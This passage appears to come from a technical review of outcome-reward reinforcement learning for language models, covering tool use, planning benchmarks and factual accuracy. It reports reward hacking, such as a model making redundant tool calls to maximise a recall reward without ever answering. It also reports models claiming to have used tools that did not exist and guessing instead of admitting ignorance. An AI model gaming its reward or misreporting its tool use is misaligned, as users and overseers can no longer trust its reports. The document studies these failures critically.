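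The reward then depends on how hard the question is. Let $d$ be the share of the 16 rollouts that were wrong, $c_i$ the number of calls in rollout $i$, and $c_{\min}$ the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout. The original reward $R_i$ becomes

$$\tilde R_i=\big[d+(1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c_i-c_{\min})}\big]R_i,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (A rollout with no calls pays nothing.) Take $\beta=0.5$ and a correct rollout with three calls, on a question that another rollout answered correctly with none. If 14 of the 16 rollouts were right, the reward falls from 1 to 0.32. If only two were right, it falls to 0.90. A wrong answer scores zero however many calls it took, so a group of wrong answers no longer pushes the model away from tools. The formula does have one odd effect. A badly formatted rollout scores −1, and multiplying that by a smaller factor makes the punishment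 milder when the rollout contains more calls.

On four sets of knowledge questions, EAPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of exactly matching answers from GRPO's 35.5% to 41.2% and cut the average number of tool calls from 2.87 to 2.08. On mathematics it raised accuracy from 60.2% to 63.5%, but the number of calls barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.99. EAPO also adjusts the weight of individual tokens according to the model's confidence, so the accuracy gains may not come from the penalty.

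Results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, suggest that tool overuse is only partly solved. The untrained model answered 90.2% of the problems correctly without any tool. After EAPO, it answered 92.0% correctly but still made 1.01 tool calls per problem.

Counting tool calls doesn't show whether the model used the results. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) audited image models and found that the benefit of tools came from a minority of rollouts, while in many others the model ignored the returned evidence or called tools in an incoherent order. The paper suggests that outcome-only rewards are responsible, but notes that proving this would take training runs that differ only in the reward.

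### Paying for the calls directly

Developers can also score the calls themselves, as in ToolRL, but a study of chemistry tools shows that this can go badly wrong. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that need two to six dependent calls, such as looking up a compound's database number and then using it to get the molecular weight. Each question came with a reference chain of correct calls, and the chains averaged 3.15 calls.

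One of the rewards tested was recall, the share of the reference calls that the model made with the right arguments. This reward did not penalize calls outside the reference chain. After 100 steps of training with it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them to tools it had already used. It called 98% of the reference tools, but only 20% of its calls were to a tool the reference required. In 97% of episodes, it used up its allowance without giving an answer.

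An answer-only reward would have given those episodes zero. But this reward was computed from the tool calls alone, so the model gained no reward by stopping to answer, and another call could only increase the reward.

The fix was to add precision, the share of the model's calls that belong in the chain. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2h}{c+g},$$

where $h$ is the number of matching calls, $c$ the number the model made and $g$ the number in the reference. A model that makes all three reference calls and 15 others has perfect recall but an F1 of only 6/21, or 0.29. Dariani and colleagues tried three rewards with an F1 term. With each of them the model averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls, and every episode ended in an answer.

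Choosing tools more accurately did not always lead to more correct answers. Some models were also trained in two stages, first on worked examples and then with the F1 reward. On Llama-3.1-8B, the second stage raised the F1 score for choosing tools from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the share of correct final answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers rose from 65.5% to 68.5%. The test had only 200 questions, so these changes amount to 11 and 6 answers, and neither is conclusive. Rewarding the final answer as well did not help, but the check required the exact values that the tools had returned. Only 57% of numerical values matched exactly, while 92% were within 1%, so the check often penalized answers for rounding.

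*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents DART, a method that gets a model to try tools without rewarding it for trying them. DART is meant for reasoning models that already write long traces in plain text. Li and colleagues found that telling such a model to use tools affects the answer it writes after reasoning but not the reasoning itself, so the reasoning contains no tool calls to reinforce.

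DART inserts the start of a tool call into the model's reasoning. For each question, the model first writes two ordinary rollouts. The training program then looks for the ends of clauses where the model was most uncertain about the next token. It picks one where a remark about using code would be a fairly natural continuation, inserts the remark and the marker that opens a code block, and has the model continue from there twice. After three rounds of this there are eight rollouts, which form a tree because many of them share a beginning.

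Only a correct final answer earns a reward. The value $r(s)$ of a segment $s$ is the share of the rollouts passing through it that end correctly, and its advantage is

$$A(s)=\big[r(s)-r(\text{root})\big]+\big[r(s)-r(\text{parent})\big],$$

where the root stands for the whole tree and the parent is the segment just before. Suppose half of the eight rollouts are right. At one branching point, the original text continues to a wrong answer and both continuations with code reach the right one. The shared beginning then has a value of 2/3. Each continuation with code gets an advantage of 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and the text continuation gets −0.5 − 0.67 = −1.17. If all three had reached the right answer, all three would have received the same advantage. Code therefore gains on text only where it led to a better result.

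The comparisons for Qwen3-4B-Thinking support the diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved and the average number of times the model ran code on the 2024 exam.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 46.4 | 0 |
| Answer reward, text only | 69.2 | 61.5 | 0 |
| Answer reward, prompt offers code | 71.3 | 61.3 | 0 |
| Answer reward plus bonus for early code | 70.6 | 63.9 | 10.1 |
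| DART | 73.5 | 65.6 | 10.7 |

When the prompt merely offered code, the trained model never used it. A bonus for using code early led to many calls, but DART scored higher with about as many. That ranking is less certain than the finding that the model never used code when merely offered it, because the margins are only two or three points on 30-problem exams. DART also doesn't penalize redundant calls, and ten code runs per problem is a lot for a gain of about four points over text alone.

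### Calling tools that do not exist

All of these models had the tools they needed. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the right tool is missing. Its benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, covers 296 tools and tests each in two settings. In the first, the user asks for a particular tool, but the model has no tools. In the second, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both is that the request can't be fulfilled. When asked to use a restaurant tool that didn't exist, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used it and gave an address in "Foodville".

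DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses. It counted a response as a hallucination if the model invented a tool, used the irrelevant one, or simply answered the question. The rates therefore measure how often the model failed to decline, not just how often it invented a tool.

In the first of four kinds of experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic tool tasks, rewarding the outcome. Hallucination rose steadily, from 34.8% to 90.2% when the model had no tool and from 54.7% to 100% when it had an irrelevant one. The model's score on one test of instruction following fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%, and its score on multi-turn tool tasks improved, so it had not simply become worse at following instructions.

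To test whether the model had just overlearned the habit of calling tools, the researchers trained it on GSM8K instead, which involves no tools. Hallucination rose again in both settings, so practice with tools can't be the only cause.

Then they compared existing models with and without enhanced reasoning. Versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces hallucinated more than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions, but such pairs also differ in other parts of their training. Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on and off. With no tool available, switching it on raised the 8-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more responses out of 296. With an irrelevant tool available, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%.

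To try to separate the effects of reasoning from those of reinforcement learning, Yin and colleagues' last experiment repeated the tool training without letting the model write out its reasoning before calling a tool. The table shows the result, along with two attempts to fix the model that did reason. Hallucination rates are percentages, and the last column is the reward on ordinary tool tasks.

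| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| … plus an instruction not to invent tools | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| … plus preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucination is most closely associated with the reasoning step. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the model without reasoning also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the model with reasoning. Hallucination might instead grow with how much a model has learned from this kind of reward, whether or not it reasons. Comparing the two models at the same reward would help separate these explanations, and the versions the researchers saved every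 100 steps might make that possible.

Another, simpler possible explanation is that neither kind of training ever rewarded declining. Every synthetic tool task came with the tools needed to solve it, and every GSM8K problem has an answer. If a model declined some of the time at first, training would tend to remove that behavior. The experiments don't test this explanation, since none of the training included requests that the model should decline.

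Measurements of the model's internal activity do not settle the question. After the mathematics training, this activity had changed more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, which Yin and colleagues interpret as unintended damage to the model's handling of tools. After the tool training, however, it had changed about equally on both.

The two repairs in the table were an extra instruction and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The instruction did almost nothing. The DPO pairs favoured an honest refusal when the tool was missing and a correct call when it was available. DPO greatly reduced hallucination, but the model lost about half of the reward it had gained in training. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, but two repairs tried on one model are weak evidence for that claim.

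None of the responses to Yin and colleagues' findings is a direct replication. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the findings and uses them to argue for training models to abstain, but reports no new experiments testing them. Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn*, counted calls to non-existent tools in the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley leaderboard. They found none in 2,599 calls by five Anthropic models. In the Qwen3 family, the rate was 0% for the smallest model, 1.87% at 14 billion parameters and 0% again at 32 billion. These rates are compatible with the much higher ones from SimpleToolHalluBench, which never provides the right tool, but they suggest that models rarely invent tools in more ordinary work. Akash and Gupta did not compare models before and after reasoning training, so the causal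 claim still rests on Yin and colleagues' experiments.

The program that runs the test can also cause fabrication. Among runs with wrong results, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found fabrication rates of 0% to 42.5% across 13 models. In nearly all the commercial models' runs where no tool was run, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the test program accepted the answer before running the call. The paper therefore treats each rate as a property of the model in that set-up.

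The problem is common under a looser definition. *StateMirror* (2026) looked for calls by coding agents that were not grounded in the state of their environment, and found at least one in 43.9% of 4,398 runs. Such calls appeared in 32.3% of the runs that solved the task, where a reward for the outcome would reinforce them along with the good calls.

### When multi-step training collapses

Training sometimes destroys tool use. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. The reward was 1 if the model completed the whole interaction correctly, including the required calls, and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 3.5% on the test tasks before training and 0% after. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

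The failure began with control tokens, the special markers that open and close a tool call or end the model's turn. Early in training, Qwen2.5 kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Later, it put stray markers in the middle of replies. In the end, it mostly wrote the marker that opens a call, immediately followed by the one that ends the turn. Hao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had made these few tokens far too likely. They document the change well but do not derive its cause from the training objective.

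They also claim that the underlying ability to use tools remained intact. Their evidence comes from ACEBench, a different set of tool tasks. When the tasks used the call format from training, the collapsed model scored 0% and the untrained model scored 31.6%. When the tasks used ACEBench's own format, the collapsed model scored 24.8% and the untrained model scored 26.0%. The collapsed model could not have scored 24.8% if it had lost the ability to choose tools and fill in arguments.

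However, both models scored zero on the multi-turn part of the test in ACEBench's format, so only the ability to make single calls survived. The training was supposed to teach multi-step tasks, and these results don't show that the model had learned to do them and failed only because its format was broken. The trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one.

The repairs all add supervised training on correct examples. The table gives the average percentage of leaderboard tasks solved at the end of training.

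| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Worked examples first | 17.3 | 0.0 |
| Alternating with solutions to failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Alternating, with written analyses of errors | 25.8 | 19.5 |

Only the alternating methods worked for both models. Hao and colleagues attribute Qwen3's collapse after training on worked examples to a format mismatch, because its prompts during reinforcement learning contained an empty reasoning section that the examples lacked. Placing correct solutions among the rollouts didn't prevent collapse, nor did giving hints before a rollout and deleting them for the update. DART keeps its hints in the trace, so its model trains on the same text it continued from. The alternating methods also made the models dependent on one format. On ACEBench's own format, the two methods left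 Qwen2.5 at 8.8% and 12.0%, less than half its score before training.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) offers an explanation based on the reward. The paper trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with code, using a version of GRPO that computes the average score over turns. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a reference model without tools. The model kept calling tools about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

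When a call fails, the model tends to try again, so wrong rollouts accumulate calls. Every call in a wrong rollout gets that rollout's negative advantage, even if the call worked. Suppose a right and a wrong rollout have two turns each, with advantages of +1 and −1. If the right one contains 40 tool-call tokens and the wrong one 100, the advantages on those tokens add up to −60. The paper proves that, before clipping has any effect, this total is negative exactly when wrong rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than right ones. Averaging the loss over all tokens, as DAPO does, makes the problem worse by giving long rollouts more weight. In 73.6% of training batches, this weighting alone turned the total from positive to negative.

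Rewarding the outcome increases tool calls when they are more common in correct rollouts and reduces them when they are more common in incorrect ones. This may explain why tool use grows in some studies and fades in others.

The proposed repair, TACA, raises the advantages of all tool-call tokens for a question by the same amount whenever their average is negative, so that the average becomes zero. This preserves the difference in advantage between calls in correct and incorrect rollouts. TACA also compares the average reward with and without tools on the same question, and adjusts the tokens that begin a call or an answer accordingly. Finally, it keeps training the model to reproduce calls from earlier correct rollouts. Average accuracy on six reasoning tests was 4.6 points higher than with the unrepaired method for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 3.6 points higher for a 3-billion-parameter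 model. TACA's last component is supervised training on correct calls, much like the repairs that worked for Hao and colleagues, so the gains don't show which account of the collapse is right.

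## Planning inside the trace and plans that can be checked

A model that calls its tools correctly still has to decide what to do and in what order. Hierarchical planning means choosing subgoals first and then working out the steps for each. Someone planning a week in Italy might choose three cities, then look for trains and hotels, and drop one city if the total is over budget. A model writes its whole reasoning trace as one string of tokens, so the trace has no separate place for subgoals.

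The claim that outcome rewards teach planning could mean that traces come to contain explicit planning, or that the finished plans get better. Either can happen without the other. A model can write "let's try a different approach" and then repeat its mistake, or produce a valid timetable without naming a subgoal.

### Marking the planning in a trace

DeepSeek counted single words such as "wait" in R1-Zero's traces. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, use a longer list of phrases to support a much stronger claim. They argue that models learn a division between planning and execution from human-written solutions during pretraining, and that they rediscover it during reinforcement learning because it helps to solve problems.

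They sort the tokens of each trace into two groups. Planning tokens belong to phrases that steer the solution, by drawing a conclusion ("we can use the fact that"), branching off or going back to an earlier point. Everything else counts as execution, including arithmetic, substitutions and formatting. They call the steering phrases strategic grams and describe an automatic way to find them:

1. Extract every sequence of three to five words from a large collection of successful solutions.
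2. Group sequences with similar meanings, using a model that turns text into vectors.
3. Count how many solutions contain at least one phrase from each group, and keep the top fifth of the groups.

The phrase "let's consider the case" can appear in the solution to almost any problem, while a particular calculation applies to only a few.

The researchers then followed both groups of tokens through the training of eight models. For execution tokens they tracked perplexity, which is low when the model gives its own tokens a high probability. For planning tokens they measured the variety of phrases, which they call semantic entropy:

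$$H=-\sum_g p_g\log p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of phrase $g$ among all the strategic grams the model writes. $H$ is low when a few phrases dominate and high when the model uses many phrases about equally often.

They describe two overlapping phases. Early in training, the perplexity of execution tokens drops sharply and then levels off. After that, the variety of planning phrases keeps rising, along with accuracy and trace length. They think the model first masters routine steps and then improves mainly by finding better strategies. The first phase was short or absent in stronger models such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Base went through the first phase, but its planning phrases never became more varied, and its accuracy stagnated and then fell.

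As a further check, GPT-4o classified the errors in failed attempts. Planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors in every model examined. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, however, the other errors did not fall at all, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model masters routine steps first. Wang and colleagues suggest that better execution can't rescue an attempt with the wrong strategy. It is also possible that the model only became more confident in its calculations, since perplexity measures confidence and not correctness.

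A bigger problem is that the list, which the appendix prints in full, includes "but", "so", "now", "since", "thus" and "okay" alongside phrases like "let's backtrack" and "the key insight is". A search for sequences of three to five words could not have found these single words. The paper gives "so we add 5 to both sides" as an example of a low-level step, yet a literal match against the list would mark the "so" as planning. The measured variety could therefore rise just because the model joins its sentences differently, even if its strategy stays the same.

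Wang and colleagues tested the list by removing 30% of the phrases at random, and the curves for semantic entropy looked the same. So the result doesn't depend on a few particular phrases, but a list of only connectives might well pass the same test. Finding out whether a phrase functions as planning requires looking at what follows it, for instance whether the model tries anything different after announcing a different approach.

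### Extra credit for planning phrases

If strategy is the bottleneck, it makes sense to concentrate the training signal there. Wang and colleagues do this with HICRA (hierarchy-aware credit assignment), which changes the advantage $\hat A$ that GRPO gives to planning tokens and leaves all the others alone:

$$\hat A^{\text{HICRA}}=\hat A+\alpha\,|\hat A|.$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.2, planning tokens get 20% more credit than other tokens in a correct rollout and are penalized 20% less in a wrong one.

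As a side effect, this acts as a small bonus for using any phrase on the list, whether or not the phrase helps, because the added term is never negative. For example, if two of eight rollouts are right, those two get an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25, since the version of GRPO used here doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If "let me verify" appears once in every rollout, these advantages sum to zero, so ordinary training has no net effect on the phrase. With HICRA the advantages become +0.90 and −0.20, which sum to +0.60 across the eight rollouts. HICRA did produce a greater variety of planning phrases than GRPO, but some of that may come directly from the bonus.

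The test scores are better evidence because they don't depend on the list. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by models trained with GRPO and by models trained with HICRA.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5 → 73.1 | 60.0 → 65.1 | 96.2 → 97.2 | 72.7 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9 → 31.0 | 23.8 → 27.6 | 83.0 → 89.0 | 45.8 → 48.1 |
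| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3 → 18.8 | 11.4 → 14.8 | 77.6 → 80.2 | 41.9 → 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9 → 8.3 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 53.0 → 54.8 | 20.3 → 21.2 |

The Qwen models gained between 2.5 and 6.1 points on the AIME exams. Llama gained little, and its scores fell on two of the six tests in the full comparison. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the paper also lists an earlier training recipe, Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose scores oddly match HICRA's exactly on four of the six tests. So although HICRA beat GRPO on this model, it did not clearly beat the best alternative.

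Where HICRA helped, it may have done so by keeping attempts varied, as DAPO's higher clipping limit does, rather than by improving planning. More than half of the planning tokens come at points where the model is unusually uncertain about what to write next. Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs already used the higher limit, but HICRA could be adding to its effect. They compared HICRA with a method that encourages variety in all tokens alike, and that method made traces longer without improving accuracy. A more informative control would give the same bonus to equally common phrases unrelated to planning.

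### Building the levels into training

Another approach, still unusual, is to design training around several levels from the start. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that nearly all methods for language models assign credit from the full result of a rollout, although classical reinforcement learning offers alternatives.

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) is one such alternative, designed for tasks that take several turns, such as a conversation or a series of commands. A high-level component learns to estimate how much each turn contributes to the eventual reward, and a low-level component uses that estimate to train the model to write the turn's tokens. A useful turn in a failed conversation can therefore still receive credit. But the two levels are turns and tokens, so the model doesn't have to state a subgoal.

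In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) require an explicit plan. Their agent has to find suitable tools in a large library before it can use them, so it alternates between exploration and execution. When exploring, it lists the abilities it lacks and searches for several tools at once. When executing, it writes down the available tools, which calls depend on which, and a schedule. For example, to advise someone on cycling to tomorrow's first meeting, it would have to read the calendar first, and could then request the route and the weather forecast in parallel. If a tool is missing or unusable, the agent goes back to exploring.

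The model, Qwen3-4B, first trained on demonstrations that a team of cooperating agents had produced. The reinforcement learning that followed used rewards at three levels. The step reward checks the format, including whether a plan is present. The trajectory reward combines the quality of the final answer with the share of reference tools that the agent found and used. Between them is the phase reward, which scores the plans themselves:

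$$R_{\text{phase}}=\frac{g}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\ell_1\,(w_1+w_2\ell_2+w_3\ell_3+w_4\ell_4).$$

Here $P$ is the number of phases and the $w$'s are weights. For each phase, $\ell_1$ is 1 if the search returned the tools that the plan lists, $\ell_2$ is 1 if the stated dependencies match a reference graph, and $\ell_3$ is 1 if the schedule is consistent with that graph. $\ell_4$ is the share of scheduled calls that the agent carried out successfully. Several language models built the graph by voting on which tools need the output of others, so its links are the models' opinions rather than facts about the software. The factor $g$ is the score of the final answer, limited to between 0 and 1, so even a good plan earns nothing when $g$ is 0.

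The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the first attempt in two sets of tool tasks. API-Bank has only 50 tasks, so each one counts for two percentage points.

| Training | ToolBench | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 16 |
| Demonstrations only | 31.9 | 20 |
| Demonstrations and all three rewards | 49.7 | 24 |
| … without the step reward | 44.2 | 14 |
| … without the phase reward | 44.6 | 18 |
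| … with the phase reward not tied to the answer | 40.6 | 20 |

The phase reward added five points on ToolBench. Without it, the agent took slightly fewer turns, and Yue and colleagues suspect that it issued some calls before it had the information those calls needed. In the last row, rewarding plans regardless of the answer did worse on ToolBench than not rewarding plans at all. Since the model writes the plan that the reward scores, it can produce a consistent plan that leaves out a tool the task requires.

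These comparisons don't include a version trained on the answer alone, so they don't show how much the extra levels add to an ordinary outcome reward. The pattern across tasks fits the claim about planning. With two attempts per task, the best agent built on OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 was ahead on tasks that need one tool, at 62.9% against 58.4%. Yue and colleagues' agent led by 8 to 10 points on tasks that need several. However, their agent had trained on tasks from ToolBench's own training set, and the GPT-4.1 agents had no such training in this study.

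### Plans that a validator accepts

Some planning problems allow a stricter test, because a program can check the plan itself. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language for such problems, a domain lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes, and a problem gives a starting state and a goal. In a delivery domain, for example, a truck can unload a parcel only where the truck is parked. A program called VAL works through a proposed plan and accepts it if every action is possible at its point in the plan and the goal holds at the end.

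Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used VAL both to test a model and to reward it. They generated 40,000 problems from ten domains of a 2023 planning competition and solved each one with a conventional planner. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate the solutions, which contained the plan but no reasoning. After three passes through the data, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the same ten domains.

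The original model almost never earned the reward, so reinforcement learning started from a model that had already made one supervised pass over plans in a compact notation. That model produced valid plans 51.9% of the time. One pass of reinforcement learning with rewards from VAL raised this to 78.1%. Three supervised passes in the same notation reached only 72.2%, so reinforcement learning helped more than further imitation. The resulting model still did worse than one trained to imitate plans in the standard notation, and a pass of reinforcement learning took about five times as long as a supervised pass.

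The results behind these averages vary widely between domains. On Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, the rewarded model scored 92%, compared with 4% after three supervised passes in the compact notation. On a domain about parking cars, it scored 14%, compared with 62% after the supervised passes. Each figure comes from one training run and 100 test problems.

On the two unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase, none of the models produced a valid plan for any of the 500 problems, with or without reinforcement learning. Most of the plans had the right syntax and seldom broke the rules for individual actions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The models had apparently learned something about how actions work in general, but not how to choose actions that serve a goal under new rules.

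Their success on the familiar domains also depended partly on how the problems were worded. When the researchers trained and tested a model on problems with arbitrary symbols in place of meaningful names, the average fell from 82.9% to 71.4%. On the Maintenance domain it fell from 98% to zero.

The reward did little to discourage wandering. A valid plan earned 1, a plan that ran but missed the goal earned 0.1, and a plan with an impossible action earned −0.1. If one of three rollouts wanders and the other two attempt something impossible, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the wandering plan an advantage of +1.41, the same as a perfect plan would have received in its place. Training therefore sometimes reinforced plans that missed the goal. That reinforcement can't be the cause of the failure on new domains, because the models without reinforcement learning wandered too.

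### Travel plans from a few hundred examples

Two other studies from 2026 reach more optimistic conclusions with far fewer problems. Both use TravelPlanner, a set of trip requests that specify a budget and preferences such as a type of food or transport. A plan succeeds completely only if it satisfies every requirement.

In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated planning problems of more than 30 types, including timetables, staff rosters, delivery routes and emergency response. Each problem states everything the model needs in ordinary language and comes with a checklist for verifying the answer. They used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 300 of these problems. For comparison, they trained the same model on a similar number of problems that human annotators had written from scratch. The table gives the percentage of completely correct plans on TravelPlanner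 and on ChinaTravel, another set of travel requests.

| Training problems | TravelPlanner | ChinaTravel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 50.9 |
| Written by people | 33.9 | 52.4 |
| PlanningBench | 46.9 | 58.4 |

The gains on TravelPlanner are large for so little training, though a rise in perfect plans doesn't have to come from better coordination. The model met 92% of individual requirements, up from 81%. If a plan had six independent requirements, that improvement alone would raise the share of perfect plans from 28% to 61%, more than the model achieved. So the model may be making fewer separate mistakes while planning much as it did before.

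The type of problem seems to matter more than the number. An early batch of about 1,000 problems brought no clear gains and made the model worse at following general instructions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that those problems allowed too many partly acceptable answers, so the model could earn reward for meeting a few local requirements. They then favoured problems with a single or clearly specified best solution. On three tests of instruction following, the later problems raised the average score by 7.1 points, compared with 0.8 for a comparable set with looser solutions. They say this explanation needs more systematic experiments.

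*CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning directly with supervised training on the same small sets of problems. For TravelPlanner the researchers had 45 training requests and 180 test requests, and for Blocksworld 100 and 500. Plain reinforcement learning used only the benchmark's own check of the finished plan. CARL adds a second term:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\setminus C})\big],$$

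where $x$ is the request, $x_{\setminus C}$ is the same request with its constraints deleted, and $y$ is the response. The added term is large when deleting the constraints would make the response much less likely. It therefore encourages the model to take account of the budget and the preferences, though it can't tell whether the model obeys them. These are the success rates of Qwen3-8B, in percent.

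| Training | TravelPlanner | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 31.2 |
| Supervised | 8.3 | 14.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, finished plan only | 45.0 | 73.8 |
| CARL | 56.1 | 77.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the plain outcome reward. CARL's extra 11 points on TravelPlanner amount to 20 more successful plans out of 180. On Blocksworld, giving the added term ten times its usual weight pushed performance far below that of plain reinforcement learning, probably because the model was learning to react to the constraints at the expense of solving the task.

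The gains hardly carried over to other tasks. On TripCraft, a harder set of travel requests built from real data, the models trained on TravelPlanner produced completely correct plans 0.2% of the time with the plain reward and 1.1% with CARL, up from zero before training. On household tasks in a simulated environment, the models trained on Blocksworld scored 18.8% with the plain reward and 21.1% with CARL, slightly below the original model's 21.9%. Qi and colleagues describe CARL's transfer as superior, and it did beat plain reinforcement learning, but the absolute figures are very low.

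### Why the conclusions differ

The results of supervised training differ largely because the amount of training data differed. Belcamino and colleagues had thousands of solved problems per domain, and their small model reached 90% on Blocksworld through imitation alone. Qi and colleagues trained a larger model on 100 solved examples, and it got worse at Blocksworld. Each example shows only one of many valid plans and gives no reasoning, so a model with few examples may memorize them. Outcome reward training gives credit for any valid plan and lets the model try each problem many times, so the model learns much more from a small set of problems.

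"Unseen" also means different things in these studies. TravelPlanner was a new benchmark for the model trained on PlanningBench, but travel and routing was one of the six problem families in its training data. Before that training, the model could already write a perfect travel plan more than a quarter of the time. Rover and Briefcase had new actions and rules, and there was no sign of an existing ability for the reward to strengthen. CARL's poor results on TripCraft show that even two sets of travel requests can differ too much for skill on one to transfer to the other.

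The models also differed in size and in whether they reasoned before answering. Qi and colleagues found that plain reinforcement learning failed on Blocksworld with Qwen3-1.7B because the model's attempts never earned the reward. Belcamino and colleagues used the same model, and theirs learned to write actions without reasoning first. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain puzzle, writing intermediate steps made long problems solvable. The score of zero on new domains is therefore strong evidence about a small model that writes plans directly, but much weaker evidence about a large one that reasons first.

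These results indicate that rewarding only the finished plan can make a model much better at the kind of planning it practises, and sometimes at closely related kinds. None of the experiments shows a model learning to plan in a world with unfamiliar rules.

### Longer tasks

Models can now finish much longer tasks, which people often take as a sign of better planning. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's current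 tasks can measure reliably.

Outcome rewards became common during this period, but developers also changed model size, pretraining data, other stages of post-training and the software that connects models to tools. The trend is based on finished products, so it can't separate the effects of these changes. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean better planning. Suppose a task is a series of steps and one error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon even if the model plans no better than before.

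## Factual accuracy when only right answers are rewarded

The remaining claim is that outcome rewards make a model "truth-seeking". This can mean that the model gives correct answers, that it makes no false statements in its reasoning, or that it recognizes and admits what it doesn't know. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might write in its chain of thought that Canberra is the country's largest city and must therefore be the capital. The answer is right, but the largest city is Sydney. The same model might make up a name when asked for the mayor of a village it has never read about. A reward based only on correct answers gives full credit to the Canberra response and scores the invented name no lower than an admission of ignorance.

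### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Their explanation for such guesses is the way tests score them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, then

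$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid\text{answer}]=p,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid\text{abstain}]=0.$$

Answering is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever $p$, the chance of being right, is above zero. Even a randomly guessed calendar date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented material.

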